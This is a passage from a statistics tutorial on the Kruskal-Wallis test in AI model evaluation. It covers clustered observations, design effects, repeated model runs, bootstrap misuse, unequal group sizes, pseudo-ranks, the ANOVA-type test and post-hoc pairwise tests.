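The difference between older and newer code was not significant for six of the seven models, and the researchers describe performance on the two sets as nearly identical. But Codestral's mean pass rate was 4.6 points higher on the older code, with a confidence interval from 4.3 points lower to 13.7 points higher. This interval is consistent with either no benefit from familiar code or a considerable one.

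The intervals for some other models are more informative than their p-values. GPT-4.1 scored 6.3 points lower on the older code, with an interval from 14.0 points lower to 2.1 points higher. That interval is fairly good evidence against a large advantage on the older code, which a non-significant result alone could not provide. The researchers call the comparison "suggestive rather than a definitive test of memorization", partly because they could not confirm what the models had seen in training.

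They also used non-significant Mann-Whitney tests to argue that the two sets of real classes were comparable. The older classes averaged 74 lines of code and the newer ones 188, but the p-value was 0.26. If that test included all 200 classes from each set, the difference in means is more than five times its standard error, so the sets clearly differ in mean length even though the rank test found no significant difference. Any comparison of pass rates between them could therefore partly reflect the kinds of classes they contain.

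## What counts as one independent observation?

The Kruskal-Wallis test assumes that the scores are independent. Two scores from the same group are independent if knowing one doesn't help predict the other. Scores for clips from one Paris square aren't independent if a network that gets one clip wrong is more likely to get another wrong.

The test assumes independent observations when calculating how much the groups' average ranks would vary by chance. An average of 420 independent scores varies little, but if the scores come from 14 places, and clips from the same place tend to be right or wrong together, one or two unusual places can shift the average a lot. The test then underestimates the chance variation, so H tends to be too large and the p-value too small. Converting scores to ranks doesn't fix this, and neither does adding more clips from the same places.

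Many test sets contain several questions about one passage, or the same question in several languages. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, measured how much such clusters add to the uncertainty of a model's overall score. On the reading test DROP, which has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the correct standard error was 3.05 times the one that assumes independence. The ratio was 1.88 on MGSM, which has 250 mathematics questions, each in ten languages, and only 1.10 on RACE-H, another reading test.

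The unit of analysis is whatever the analyst counts as one observation. The right choice depends on what the conclusion is about.

### Clips, locations and training runs

In the sound study, the unit could be a clip, a location or a training run.

Mesaros and colleagues recorded each location in two or three sessions of a few minutes, with short gaps between them. Neighbouring clips therefore share a street, the weather and sometimes a passing tram. With about 30 clips from each of 83 locations, a test on clips supports at most a conclusion about other clips from those locations. It would support a conclusion about a whole city if the researchers had drawn each clip at random from all the sound in that city.

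A test on locations would use one score per location, such as the proportion of its clips that the network classified correctly. It would support a conclusion about other locations in the six cities, if the recorded ones are typical. Someone who asks whether a classifier works as well in Paris as in Vienna wants that kind of conclusion. But there are only about 14 test locations per city, or one or two for each class of scene, and some scenes are much harder to classify than others. The baseline network of Mesaros and colleagues recognised 40.4% of clips from public squares and 80.5% of clips from streets with traffic, so a city would look worse just for having one extra square among its test locations.

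If we treat each of the five training runs by Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues as one observation per city, we have 30 accuracies, five for each city. The runs differ only in the random choices made during training, and all five networks classify the same clips. A test on these accuracies therefore supports a conclusion about further training runs scored on the same clips. It can show that a network trained this way reliably does worse on the Paris clips, but not that it does worse in Paris generally. If the Paris clips happen to come from unusually difficult parts of the city, the gap will reappear each time the network is retrained.

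The study's finding that cities differ significantly therefore applies only to the recorded locations, whether the unit was a clip or a run. It doesn't establish a difference between the cities themselves. The device comparison has a further problem because the phones recorded at the same moments as device A, so the scores for different devices are matched and not independent.

### The design effect

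The design effect measures how much clustering increases the variance of an average. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, credits the formula to the survey statistician Leslie Kish. For clusters of m scores, it is

1 + (m − 1)ρ

where ρ is the intraclass correlation, the correlation between two scores from the same cluster.

To derive the formula, suppose each score has variance σ². The variance of the sum of m scores contains m terms of σ², one for each score, and m(m − 1) terms of ρσ², one for each ordered pair. Dividing by m² gives the variance of their average, (σ²/m) × (1 + (m − 1)ρ). The first factor is the variance the average would have if the scores were independent, and the second is the design effect.

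With 30 clips per location and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 29 × 0.1 = 3.9. Suppose each location belongs to only one city and all locations have the same number of clips. If the cities don't differ, H will then be, on average, about 3.9 times as large as it would be with independent clips. Dividing H by 3.9 gives a rough correction. With five degrees of freedom, an H of 20 has a p-value of 0.001, but the corrected value of 5.1 has a p-value of 0.40. Without the correction, a test at the 5% level would give a false positive more than 70% of the time.

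Assuming independent clips, the city accuracies for CNN6 gave an H of 17.83. The table shows how quickly this evidence weakens as the correlation rises.

| Correlation within a location | Design effect | Corrected H | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 17.8 | 0.003 |
| 0.02 | 1.58 | 11.3 | 0.046 |
| 0.05 | 2.45 | 7.3 | 0.20 |
| 0.10 | 3.90 | 4.6 | 0.47 |
| 0.20 | 6.80 | 2.6 | 0.76 |

Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues do not report this correlation, but we can judge which values are plausible. For right/wrong scores, ρ is the variance of the locations' true accuracies divided by p(1 − p), where p is the overall accuracy. CNN6 has an overall accuracy of 68.7%, so a correlation of 0.02 means that location accuracies have a standard deviation of about 7 percentage points, and a correlation of 0.1 means about 15 points. Since the networks scored little more than half their overall F1 at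 some locations, 7 points seems low. But some of the variation comes from the scene classes, and this part largely cancels out if every city has the same mix of scenes.

The design effect also shows why training runs are a poor substitute for locations. With 420 clips and an accuracy of 60%, a design effect of 3.9 raises the standard error from 2.4 points to 4.7. When Mesaros and colleagues trained their baseline network ten times, its accuracy on all the device A clips had a standard deviation of only 0.7 points. Two equally difficult cities could easily differ by five points because of which locations happened to be chosen. Repeated training runs would then produce nearly the same gap each time, even though other locations would not reproduce it.

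### Repeated answers to the same question

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so evaluators often ask the same question several times. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026) gives the example of a published index of model performance that ran 30 mathematics problems ten times each. If a model's results never changed, ten runs would contain no more information than one. But a test that treated the runs as independent would have ten times as many observations, and adding more runs could make the p-value as small as desired.

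A model's results on the same problem do change between runs, but often not by much. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (Zhou, Wen and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 models on 99 programming problems, with five runs per problem for each of two prompts. On average, a model passed all five runs or failed all five on 79.7% of the problems. The median correlation between runs of the same problem was 0.744, which gives a design effect of 1 + 4 × 0.744 = 3.98. If an analyst compared several types of problem and counted every run as a separate observation, H would be about four times too large for a conclusion about new problems of those types.

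Zhou and colleagues found that counting every run separately made the confidence intervals for a model's score about half as wide as they should be for conclusions about new problems, but about twice as wide as they should be for conclusions about the same 99 problems. When the problems are fixed, only the variation between runs is due to chance, so differences in difficulty between problems should not widen the interval.

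Averaging the runs gives one score per problem, which can count as one observation when drawing conclusions about new problems. More runs make these scores more precise, but even unlimited runs would shrink the confidence interval for the median model by only 14%. The gain could be larger at higher temperatures, where answers vary more.

### 582,400 scores from 260 sentences

*From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* tested whether language models judge people by their dialect. The researchers wrote each of 260 statements in Standard American English, African American Vernacular English (AAVE), Nigerian Standard English and Nigerian Pidgin. They presented the speaker to ten models as a possible tenant, neighbour or roommate, and measured the probability each model assigned to adjectives such as "reliable" and "lazy". This produced 582,400 scores.

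Six Kruskal-Wallis tests, one for positive and one for negative adjectives in each of three settings, gave H values from 21 to 327. The smallest p-value was about 10⁻⁷⁰, although dialect accounted for at most 0.26% of the variation in ranks. The paper acknowledges that its tests "treat correlated observations as independent", and it bases no claim on p-values alone.

The simple design effect does not apply to these H values, because every sentence appears in all four dialects. Some sentences, adjectives and models have higher scores in every dialect. The test treats these shared differences as random variation, which makes H too small. But one oddly worded Pidgin sentence can shift the scores for every adjective in every model, and the test counts each shift as separate evidence, which makes H too large. H alone is not enough to determine which effect is stronger.

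The researchers also subtracted the Standard American English score from the matching score in each other dialect. This removes the shared differences, but clustering by sentence remains a problem. For AAVE and negative adjectives, the average difference was 0.184 standard deviations above zero, and the reported t statistic (the average divided by its standard error) was 54.

In the worst case, all the differences for a sentence would be identical. There would then be only 260 independent observations, and t for AAVE would be 0.184 × √260, or about 3.0. That is still significant, so the AAVE result should hold for similar sentences. The average difference for Nigerian Pidgin was 0.120 standard deviations, which gives a worst-case t of 1.9, just short of significance at the 5% level. The true correlation between differences for the same sentence is probably well below the worst case, but whether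 the Pidgin result is significant depends on it.

A conclusion about other models needs different evidence, because the ten models tested provide at most ten observations. On this question, the paper reports that AAVE raised negative associations in nine of the ten models in the neighbour setting and in all ten in the roommate setting.

*Framing the Narrative* (2026) shows how researchers can check results when clusters overlap. Its data combined 116 survey questions with up to 2,700 invented biographies, so each question and each biography appeared many times. The researchers recalculated their standard errors to allow for both kinds of repetition. The large effect of political ideology remained significant, but several small effects of race and age did not.

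### Bootstrap draws as observations

In *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, Choi, Park and colleagues (2026) studied seven language models used as judges to rate texts and images. They calculated two measures of reliability for each judge on each rating criterion. The first is how much the judge's consistency varies when the prompt changes slightly. The second is the share of the variation in its quality estimates that reflects real differences rather than estimation error.

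This gives one value per judge for each measure. A Kruskal-Wallis test on seven untied values in seven groups always gives an H of 6, but the reported H values range from 3,441 to 6,837.

The explanation is almost certainly the bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the data and recalculates the estimate. The spread of the results indicates how uncertain the estimate is. Choi and colleagues label their table of tests "B=1000", the number of bootstrap draws. Seven judges with 1,000 draws each give 7,000 values, for which the largest possible H without ties is 6,856. The highest reported H is just below this limit. They don't state what the units were, but no other reading fits as well.

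Bootstrap draws all come from the same ratings, so taking more of them adds no new data, and a researcher can take as many as they like. As the number of draws grows, the between-group share of the variation approaches a fixed value, so H rises roughly in proportion to the number of draws. For the prompt measure on one criterion, how engaging a chat reply is, H was 3,441, which corresponds to a share of 49%. With the same share, three draws per judge would give an H of about 10 and a p-value of 0.13, while ten draws per judge would give an H of 34 and a p-value of 0.000007. The p-value therefore depends on how many draws the researcher chose to take and is no evidence that the judges differ.

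The spread of the draws is informative, but the paper's standard errors also look too small. On the same criterion, the judges' values range from 0.11 to 0.52, with standard errors between 0.001 and 0.005. If the draws varied that little, most judges' draws would hardly overlap, and H would exceed 6,000. An H of 3,441 requires much more overlap. The researchers may have divided the spread of the draws by √1000, or about 32, as if each draw were an independent measurement. If so, the gap between a judge at 0.15 and one at 0.21 could easily be due to chance.

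### Six runs of one prompt

*Social Policy of Large Language Models* asked four models to divide a national social budget among 72 categories in 12 areas. Each model answered six times for Spain and six times for Germany, with one fixed prompt per country. That makes 24 runs per country, so H cannot exceed 23 if each run counts as one observation. Six of the 22 reported values are above 23, and the largest is 49.5, for justice spending in Spain.

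The follow-up Mann-Whitney tests have the same problem. Their statistic, U, counts the pairs in which one model's score is higher than the other's. With six runs per model, there are only 36 pairs, so U cannot exceed 36, but one comparison of pension spending has a U of 628.

The reported numbers make sense if one observation was a single category within a run. The pensions area has five categories, so six runs give 30 amounts per model and 900 pairs between two models. A U of 628 then has a p-value of about 0.009, close to the reported 0.008. Justice has four categories, which would give 96 amounts in total and a maximum H of 95.

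These amounts are not independent. Each category has a typical size that recurs from run to run, and a model that spends more on one category has less left for the others. Treating the amounts as independent can exaggerate the evidence, but it can also understate it. In Spain, Claude gave pensions between 24% and 26% of the budget in all six runs, and DeepSeek between 12% and 20%. With one total per run, the two sets don't overlap, and the exact p-value is 2/924, or 0.002. This is smaller than the reported 0.008 because differences in size between the categories no longer add noise.

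Runs are a reasonable unit if the question is only whether these versions of the models would keep giving different budgets in response to this prompt. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) notes that repeated answers to one prompt may be independent draws from a model's possible outputs but are not like answers from different people. A different wording or list of categories could shift all six of a model's answers together, and more runs of the same prompt would not reveal this.

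To learn whether Claude favours pensions more generally, researchers would need many versions of the prompt. They could average the runs within each version and treat each average as one observation. Since every model would answer the same versions, comparing the models would also require a test for matched scores.

### Remedies and their costs

The simplest remedy is to calculate one score per independent cluster and run the ordinary test on those scores. Miller recommends this for repeated answers, averaging them into one score per question. In the sound study, it would reduce 2,518 clips to 83 location scores. This loses less information than the drop in numbers suggests, because with a design effect of 3.9 the clips carry only about as much information as 646 independent ones.

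However, this approach gives every location the same weight, regardless of how many clips it has. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues found that the worst locations had more clips, so an average over locations would look better than an average over clips. The analyst has to decide whether the question is about a typical location or a typical clip.

Another option is to keep the clip scores and H but calculate the p-value by permuting whole clusters, which means shuffling the city labels among locations so that all the clips from a location move together. Shuffling only among locations of the same scene class also preserves each city's mix of scenes. The method assumes that locations are exchangeable under the null hypothesis, which is doubtful if they differ greatly in size. It also needs enough clusters, because with three groups of two equally large locations, the p-value could never fall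 below 0.067, even with thousands of clips. For confidence intervals, the Python library *evalci* (2026) similarly resamples whole clusters.

Statisticians have also developed rank tests that allow for clusters directly. *Wilcoxon Rank-Based Tests for Clustered Data with R Package clusrank* (Jiang, He and colleagues, 2017) presents several of them in one package, with exact permutation versions of some. These tests use every score, but their assumptions differ, so the analyst has to choose among them. An important difference is whether they allow a cluster's size to be related to its scores, as it was in the sound study.

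A model with random effects treats each score as the sum of a group effect, a random shift shared by the whole cluster, and individual noise. It can handle clusters of unequal size and several kinds of clustering at once, but it requires stronger assumptions. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) points out that the simplest version assumes the same correlation within every cluster. Clustered standard errors, which Miller used, estimate the effect of the correlations directly from the data, without this assumption.

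Clustered standard errors tend to be too small when there are few clusters. *GYROval* cites a minimum of about 50 clusters, and reports that with 11 to 20, a test at the 5% level gives false positives 8% to 12% of the time. The sound study's 83 locations exceed this minimum in total, but each city has only about 14. For small evaluations with clustered questions, *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) favours a Bayesian model that explicitly includes the clusters.

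Random-effects models also can't always be fitted. In *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs*, Scott, Pat and Liesaputra (2026) studied how three language models process words with two meanings, such as "bank". They measured each pair of meanings at every layer of a model, and used random effects to account for these repeated measurements in the smallest language model. For the two larger ones, some values became infinite in the last layers, and in one experiment the fitting procedure failed to converge. They used the Kruskal-Wallis test instead, which can handle extreme values but treats repeated measurements as independent.

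For one of the larger models, Llama-3.2-3B, Scott and colleagues compared early, middle and late layers using 166 word pairs and 28 layers, or up to 4,648 measurements. H was 3,809 for the difference between the model's predictions for the two meanings. They could have still used ranks while accounting for the repeated measurements by taking each word pair's median in the early, middle and late layers, then ranking the three medians within each pair. This would have given them 166 independent sets of ranks. The result would almost certainly still have been significant, because the difference grew so steadily from early to late layers.

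## What goes wrong when the groups have very different sizes?

Unequal group sizes cause no problem if the scores have the same distribution in every group. The null distribution of H comes from dividing the ranks among the groups at random, which works for groups of any size. Brunner, Konietschke and colleagues (2016), in *Rank-Based Procedures in Factorial Designs*, simulated four groups of 10, 20, 30 and 40 scores with identical normal distributions. The Kruskal-Wallis test gave false positives in 4.8% of 10,000 runs, against a nominal 5%. Umlauft also found that the test controlled false positives well for five groups when one was up to three times as large as the others.

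Many test sets are much more uneven than this. The sound study had 2,518 test clips from device A and only 180 from each phone. When the groups' distributions differ, this imbalance can reduce the test's power and change the quantity it measures. If the groups also differ in spread, the imbalance can push the false positive rate well above or below 5%.

### Power depends on the smallest groups

Suppose a network classifies 70% of clips correctly on device A, 58% on device B and 53% on device C, roughly as CNN6 did when trained on all three devices. The table shows H for several test sets, assuming that the clips are independent and the observed accuracies match these values exactly.

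| Clips from A, B and C | Total | H |
|---|---|---|
| 200, 200, 200 | 600 | 12.7 |
| 2,300, 200, 200 | 2,700 | 34.0 |
| 23,000, 200, 200 | 23,400 | 40.4 |
| 900, 900, 900 | 2,700 | 57.4 |

With 2,700 clips, an equal division gives a much larger H than a lopsided one, but both values are far above the 5% cut-off of 5.99, so the imbalance would not change the conclusion. In a test set a tenth of the size, the probability of a significant result would be about 56% with 90 clips from each device, but about 36% with 230 from one and 20 from each of the other two.

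The small groups limit how precisely the analyst can measure the gaps. With 2,300 clips from device A and 200 from device B, the difference between their accuracies has a standard error of 3.6 percentage points. With 900 clips from each, it is 2.2 points. Even unlimited clips from device A would only reduce the standard error from 3.6 to 3.5 points, because nearly all the uncertainty comes from device B. For the same reason, H cannot rise above about 41 with only 200 clips from each phone.

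Throwing clips away to balance the groups would still be a mistake, because cutting device A to 200 clips would reduce H from 34 to 13. But each extra clip from device A helps less than the last, so researchers with time for more recordings would gain more by making them on the phones.

Equal groups are sensible when nobody knows which group will differ, but they don't always give the most power. If device A scored 70% and both phones scored 55%, 2,700 clips would give an H of 56 if divided equally and 65 if half came from device A. The test loses the most power when the group that differs is small. If only device C scored 55% and the others scored 70%, H would be 59 with equal groups but 19 if device C had 200 of the 2,700 clips. This is a drawback for fairness checks, where the concern is often a small group.

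### The relative effects change with the group sizes

A group's relative effect compares its scores with a mixture of all the groups, and larger groups make up more of that mixture. Brunner and colleagues illustrate this with three normal distributions whose means are 1, 0 and −1 and whose standard deviations are all 1. They calculate the relative effects for groups of 20, 10 and 5 scores, then for groups of 5, 10 and 20.

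| | Sizes 20, 10, 5 | Sizes 5, 10, 20 | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of 1 | 0.635 | 0.815 | 0.727 |
| Mean of 0 | 0.388 | 0.612 | 0.500 |
| Mean of −1 | 0.185 | 0.365 | 0.273 |

The middle group seems to score below average with the first set of sizes and above average with the second, although its distribution is the same. Its average rank also rises, from about 14 to about 22 out of 35. Average ranks from different studies are therefore hard to compare, even if the studies use the same strata and model.

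The order of the groups doesn't change in this example because each distribution is a shifted copy of the others. More generally, if one group stochastically dominates another, its relative effect is at least as high, whatever the group sizes. If neither group dominates the other, changing the group sizes can reverse the order of their relative effects.

Suppose a model always scores 0.50 in Helsinki, 0.60 in Vienna and 0.70 in London, but in Paris it scores 0.40 half the time and 0.80 the other half. Every Vienna score is higher than every Helsinki score and lower than every London score. Half the Paris scores are higher than every score from the other three cities, and the other half are lower. With 700 scores from Helsinki and 100 from each of the other cities, the relative effect is 0.80 for Vienna and 0.50 for Paris. If London has the 700 scores instead, Vienna drops to 0.20 and Paris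 stays at 0.50. Vienna goes from looking much better than Paris to looking much worse, though only the sample sizes have changed.

Such reversals cannot happen with right/wrong scores. The relative effect of a group with accuracy pᵢ is ½ + (pᵢ − p)/2, where p is the overall accuracy. Group sizes affect p, but the difference between two groups' relative effects is always half the difference between their accuracies.

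### Three dice and a signal that comes and goes

The three dice described earlier, each of which beats the next in a circle with a probability of 7/12, are a more extreme case, because the group sizes determine whether the test has anything to detect. A die's relative effect is above 0.5 if the mixture contains more rolls of the die it usually beats than of the die it usually loses to. If s₁, s₂ and s₃ are the shares of all rolls, the relative effects are:

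- ½ + (s₂ − s₃)/12 for die 1
- ½ + (s₃ − s₁)/12 for die 2
- ½ + (s₁ − s₂)/12 for die 3

With equal shares, all three are 0.5. In their 2018 paper, Brunner and colleagues also consider shares of 2/3, 1/12 and 1/4, which give relative effects of 0.486, 0.465 and 0.549. To see how quickly H grows, we can put these values into the version of the formula that uses relative effects. For large N, the contribution of the unequal effects is

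12N × Σ sᵢ(qᵢ − ½)² = 0.0098N

where qᵢ is the relative effect of die i. The correction for ties barely changes this. With 6,000 rolls, divided into 4,000, 500 and 1,500, the contribution is about 59, and an H of that size has a p-value of around 10⁻¹³. With 2,000 rolls of each die, H would average only a little over 2. The dice are the same in both experiments.

Brunner and colleagues show that a related test, the Hettmansperger-Norton test, can find opposite trends in the same dice when only their shares of the rolls change. The test uses ranks to look for a rising or falling trend across groups that have a natural order. With enough rolls, it would almost certainly find a significant rise from die 1 to die 3 under the shares above, and a significant fall under shares of 1/4, 2/3 and 1/12.

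This seems to contradict Arawjo, who says that the Kruskal-Wallis test has no power against cyclic dominance, in which each group tends to beat the next and the last tends to beat the first. The remark holds for these dice if the groups are equal in size. For every cycle of three groups, exactly one set of group proportions makes all the relative effects 0.5. For the dice, these proportions are equal because the three advantages are equal. Suppose instead that group 1 beats group 2 with a probability of 0.60, while group 2 beats group 3 and group 3 beats group 1 with a probability of 0.55. The relative effects are then all 0.5 only if group 3 is as large as the other two combined. With any other sizes, including equal ones, enough data will almost certainly give a significant result.

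### Does this happen in practice?

Such cycles may be rare. If cities differ only in how noisy they are, the noisier city in each pair will have lower scores, and no cycle can form.

Group sizes can create or remove the signal only when there is a cycle. If the groups differ but there is no cycle, at least one group tends to beat some other group and doesn't tend to lose to any. Its relative effect is above 0.5 whatever the sizes, so the test will detect a difference with enough data. Right/wrong scores don't have this problem because they cannot form cycles.

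Brunner and colleagues answer that paradoxical results "may occur in rather natural situations". However, their natural example comes from a rank test with two factors, where such results can occur even with normal distributions of equal spread. Their only example for the Kruskal-Wallis test is the dice. The reply they are answering is therefore persuasive if the analyst wants to know only whether some difference exists. It is less persuasive if the analyst also interprets relative effects or average ranks, which changed considerably with the group sizes even for three normal distributions.

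### Pseudo-ranks

A pseudo-rank is a rank calculated as if every group had the same weight. To calculate one, the analyst finds the share of each group's scores that lie below the score in question, counting ties (including the score itself) as half. The pseudo-rank is

½ + N × (the average of these shares over the groups)

An ordinary rank has the same formula, except that the share comes from all the scores pooled together.

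Bobeško (2025) works through an example with eight scores in *Astakute ja pseudo-astakute võrdlus Kruskal-Wallise testi korral*, an Estonian thesis comparing ranks and pseudo-ranks. Group 1 has the scores 1, 2 and 6, group 2 has 4 and 7, and group 3 has 3, 5 and 8. Each score equals its ordinary rank, which makes the comparison easy.

For example, the score of 6 is higher than two of the three scores in its own group. The score itself counts as half, so the share for that group is 2.5/3, or 0.833. Half of the scores in group 2 and two-thirds of those in group 3 are lower than 6. The average of 0.833, 0.5 and 0.667 is 0.667, so the pseudo-rank is 0.5 + 8 × 0.667 = 5.83.

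| Score and ordinary rank | Group | Pseudo-rank |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.94 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.83 |
| 3 | 3 | 2.72 |
| 4 | 2 | 3.83 |
| 5 | 3 | 4.94 |
| 6 | 1 | 5.83 |
| 7 | 2 | 6.94 |
| 8 | 3 | 8.06 |

Pseudo-ranks keep the scores in the same order as ordinary ranks, with tied scores still equal, and change only the spacing. Each score in group 2 counts for more than a score in the other groups because group 2 has only two scores. If all the groups had the same size, the ranks and pseudo-ranks would be identical.

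A group's unweighted relative effect is the plain average of its pairwise effects, including 0.5 for the group against itself. Subtracting 0.5 from the group's average pseudo-rank and dividing the result by N gives the same value. For the three groups, the unweighted effects are 0.296, 0.611 and 0.593, similar to the ordinary relative effects of 0.313, 0.625 and 0.604. If every score in group 1 occurred three times, the group would have nine scores with the same distribution as before. The ordinary effects would rise to 0.393, 0.714 and 0.679, while the unweighted ones would not change.

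For the dice, the unweighted relative effects are 0.5 however many times each die is rolled. With pseudo-ranks, the test therefore consistently misses this cycle, instead of detecting or missing it depending on how often the experimenter rolled each die.

Weighting groups by size is sometimes reasonable. If a developer draws test items at random from real use, a dialect's share of the test set estimates its share of use. An ordinary relative effect then gives a sensible comparison between the model's scores for that dialect and its scores for users in general. In the sound study, the group sizes reflect only how many clips the researchers chose to release from each device, so equal weights are easier to defend.

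Users may not notice which type of rank their software uses. The R function *kruskal_wallis_test* uses pseudo-ranks by default, so its result can differ from that of R's standard function when the groups have different sizes.

Bobeško writes down a simple version of the statistic that puts pseudo-ranks into the usual formula for H. Comparing it with the standard chi-squared table is unsafe when group sizes differ, because the statistic tends to be too large even when all the distributions are identical. This happens because small groups have noisy averages and, with pseudo-ranks, influence the common reference point as much as large ones. With groups of 2,300, 200 and 200, the statistic would average about 4.1 instead of 2 and exceed the 5% cut-off more than a fifth of the time. A permutation p-value would correct this because it does not rely on the chi-squared distribution.

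### The ANOVA-type test

In a 2016 paper, Brunner and colleagues developed an ANOVA-type test for unweighted relative effects. Like an analysis of variance, it compares the variation between groups with the variation expected by chance. Its null hypothesis is that these effects are all equal. This is weaker than the Kruskal-Wallis null hypothesis of identical distributions, because the effects can be equal even when the groups differ in spread or shape.

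The test has three steps:

1. Estimate each group's unweighted relative effect, subtract 0.5, square the result and add up the squares.
2. Estimate how large this sum would be on average if only chance were at work. The estimate uses the variation observed within each group, so it does not assume that the groups have equal spread.
3. Divide the first sum by the second and compare the ratio with an F distribution, whose degrees of freedom also come from the data.

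In the example with 2,300, 200 and 200 clips, the unweighted relative effects of the three devices are 0.548, 0.488 and 0.463. Their squared distances from 0.5 add up to 0.00382. Chance alone would give a sum of about 0.00043, so the observed sum is 9.0 times as large, which has a p-value of about 0.0004.

The Kruskal-Wallis test gives a far smaller p-value for the same data, about 0.00000004. The main difference is between device A and the two phones, and the Kruskal-Wallis test gives more weight to device A, whose accuracy is known precisely. The ANOVA-type test weights all three devices equally, so noise in the two small groups affects its result more. In the test set a tenth of the size, with 230, 20 and 20 clips, the ANOVA-type test would detect the difference only about 15% of the time, compared with 36% for the Kruskal-Wallis test.

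Brunner and colleagues found almost no difference in power between the two tests, but they compared them only with groups of equal size, so we can infer little about very unequal groups. With four groups of 15 normally distributed scores, one of them shifted by one standard deviation, the Kruskal-Wallis test gave a significant result in 74.2% of runs and the ANOVA-type test in 74.9%.

Unweighted relative effects have meaningful confidence intervals because their true values do not depend on the sample sizes. In an experiment with four groups of ten rats, Brunner and colleagues estimated a relative effect of 0.855 for white blood cell counts in rats given a drug and normal food, with a 95% interval from 0.818 to 0.885. The R package rankFD calculates both the test and the intervals.

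### Unequal spread and unequal size together

The formula for H uses one number, the variance of all the ranks, as the chance variation in every group. This is correct if the distributions are identical. If some groups are more spread out than others, the formula can overstate or understate the chance variation, depending on which groups are large.

An extreme case with two groups shows why. Suppose both groups have the same centre, but the scores in one are packed so tightly that every score in the other lies either above or below all of them. Neither group tends to score higher, so the true pairwise effect is 0.5. The estimated effect is the proportion of the widely spread scores that lie above the packed ones.

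Let s be the widely spread group's share of all N scores. The estimated effect varies like the proportion of heads in sN coin tosses, so its variance is 1/(4sN). For two groups, H is approximately 12N × s(1 − s) times the squared distance of the estimated effect from 0.5. Multiplying 12N × s(1 − s) by the variance gives H an average of 3(1 − s), compared with 1 when the distributions are identical.

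| Widely spread group's share of the scores | Average H | False positives at the 5% level |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.7 | 23% |
| 50% | 1.5 | 11% |
| 90% | 0.3 | less than 0.1% |

When the widely spread group is small, its average depends on a few scores that are nearly all at the extremes, and this noise can show up in the test as a false difference. When the group is large, the noise averages out and the test becomes too conservative. More data in the same proportions would not help, because the average of H depends on s but not on N.

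Real differences in spread are usually smaller. The 2016 simulations by Brunner and colleagues used four groups with standard deviations of 1, 1.41, 2 and 2.24, again with 10,000 runs for each setting. The table gives the percentage of significant results at a nominal 5% level. Every row used 100 scores in total, and no group tended to score higher than another.

| Group sizes | Spread | Kruskal-Wallis, normal scores | Kruskal-Wallis, double exponential scores | ANOVA-type test, normal scores |
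|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 each | Equal | 4.7 | 4.6 | 4.8 |
| 25 each | Unequal | 6.7 | 6.3 | 5.2 |
| 10, 20, 30, 40 | Equal | 4.8 | 5.2 | 5.8 |
| 10, 20, 30, 40 | Larger groups more spread out | 2.5 | 2.5 | 4.8 |
| 10, 20, 30, 40 | Larger groups less spread out | 12.9 | 11.8 | 6.2 |

The Kruskal-Wallis test went wrong mainly when the groups differed in both size and spread. Unequal spread alone did little harm, and unequal sizes alone did none. When the smaller groups were more spread out, the test gave false positives more than twice as often as it should. When the larger groups were more spread out, it gave them half as often as it should, which makes real differences harder to detect.

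Adding 25 scores to every group reduced the 12.9% to 9.9%. Much of this improvement probably came from more similar group sizes, since the largest group went from four times the size of the smallest to less than twice.

The ANOVA-type test's false-positive rate stayed closer to 5% when the groups had unequal spread. It was still slightly too high with the smallest unequal groups, but fell to 5.1% in the worst setting after the same increase in group size. Other tests that allow for unequal spread can be much less reliable in small samples. Wald-type tests also measure the distances between groups relative to their estimated variation, but one of the two in the simulations gave false positives in about a third of runs with five scores per group.

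The paper also reports results for log-normal scores, which are strongly skewed. The false positive rate in the worst setting was only 7.0%, presumably because the log-normal groups were less unequal in spread. Log-normal scores are exponentials of normal scores, and taking exponentials doesn't change their order, so with the same standard deviations on the normal scale, the two sets of simulations should have given the same rates. The 7.0% rate therefore doesn't show that skewness protects the test.

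Statisticians disagree about whether these results are false positives. Umlauft left the settings with unequal spread out of the results for rank tests, reasoning that the null hypothesis is false when the distributions are not identical. This is correct for someone who wants to detect any difference between distributions. But most people who run the test on a model's scores want to know whether the model does better in some groups than in others, and for them a significant result caused only by unequal spread is a false positive.

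A permutation p-value does not solve this problem. Shuffling mixes scores from the widely spread groups with scores from the others, so it still relies on equal spread, the assumption that failed.

The test can also miss real differences when the smaller groups have larger variances. In *The ANOVA F-Test Versus the Kruskal-Wallis Test*, a simulation study, the Kruskal-Wallis test lost a great deal of power under this condition when the significance level was strict and the means did not rise in regular steps from group to group.

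In machine learning, small groups can plausibly have erratic scores because groups that are rare in the test data are often rare in the training data too. The sound study, for example, had 6,122 training clips from device A and 540 from each phone. Evaluators with graded scores, such as pass rates or ratings, should therefore plot the spread in each group before relying on H. If scores in the smaller groups are clearly more spread out, the ANOVA-type test is safer, despite its lower power.

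For right/wrong scores, the Kruskal-Wallis test is usually the better of the two. Groups with the same accuracy also have the same spread, so unequal sizes do not inflate the false positive rate if the items are independent and each group has enough right and wrong answers.

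## Which groups differ, and by how much?

A significant H for six cities doesn't show which of them differ. To find out, analysts run a post-hoc test, which compares particular groups, usually every pair. Four such tests are common after the Kruskal-Wallis test. They differ in which scores they rank and how they estimate chance variation.

### Four tests for a pair of groups

Dunn (1964), in *Multiple Comparisons Using Rank Sums*, proposed keeping the ranks from the Kruskal-Wallis test and comparing two groups' average ranks:

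z = (R̄ᵢ − R̄ⱼ)/√(V(1/nᵢ + 1/nⱼ))

V is the variance of all N ranks. Without ties, it is N(N + 1)/12. Ties reduce it by Σ(t³ − t)/(12(N − 1)), where t is the number of scores in each set of ties. If all the groups have the same distribution, z is approximately standard normal.

Conover and Iman (1979), in *On Multiple-Comparisons Procedures*, use the same ranks but replace V with the variance of the ranks within the groups, V(N − 1 − H)/(N − k). This variance is smaller than V when H is above k − 1, as it is whenever H is significant, so their statistic is then larger than Dunn's. The analyst uses the statistic only if H is significant, and compares it with a t distribution with N − k degrees of freedom.

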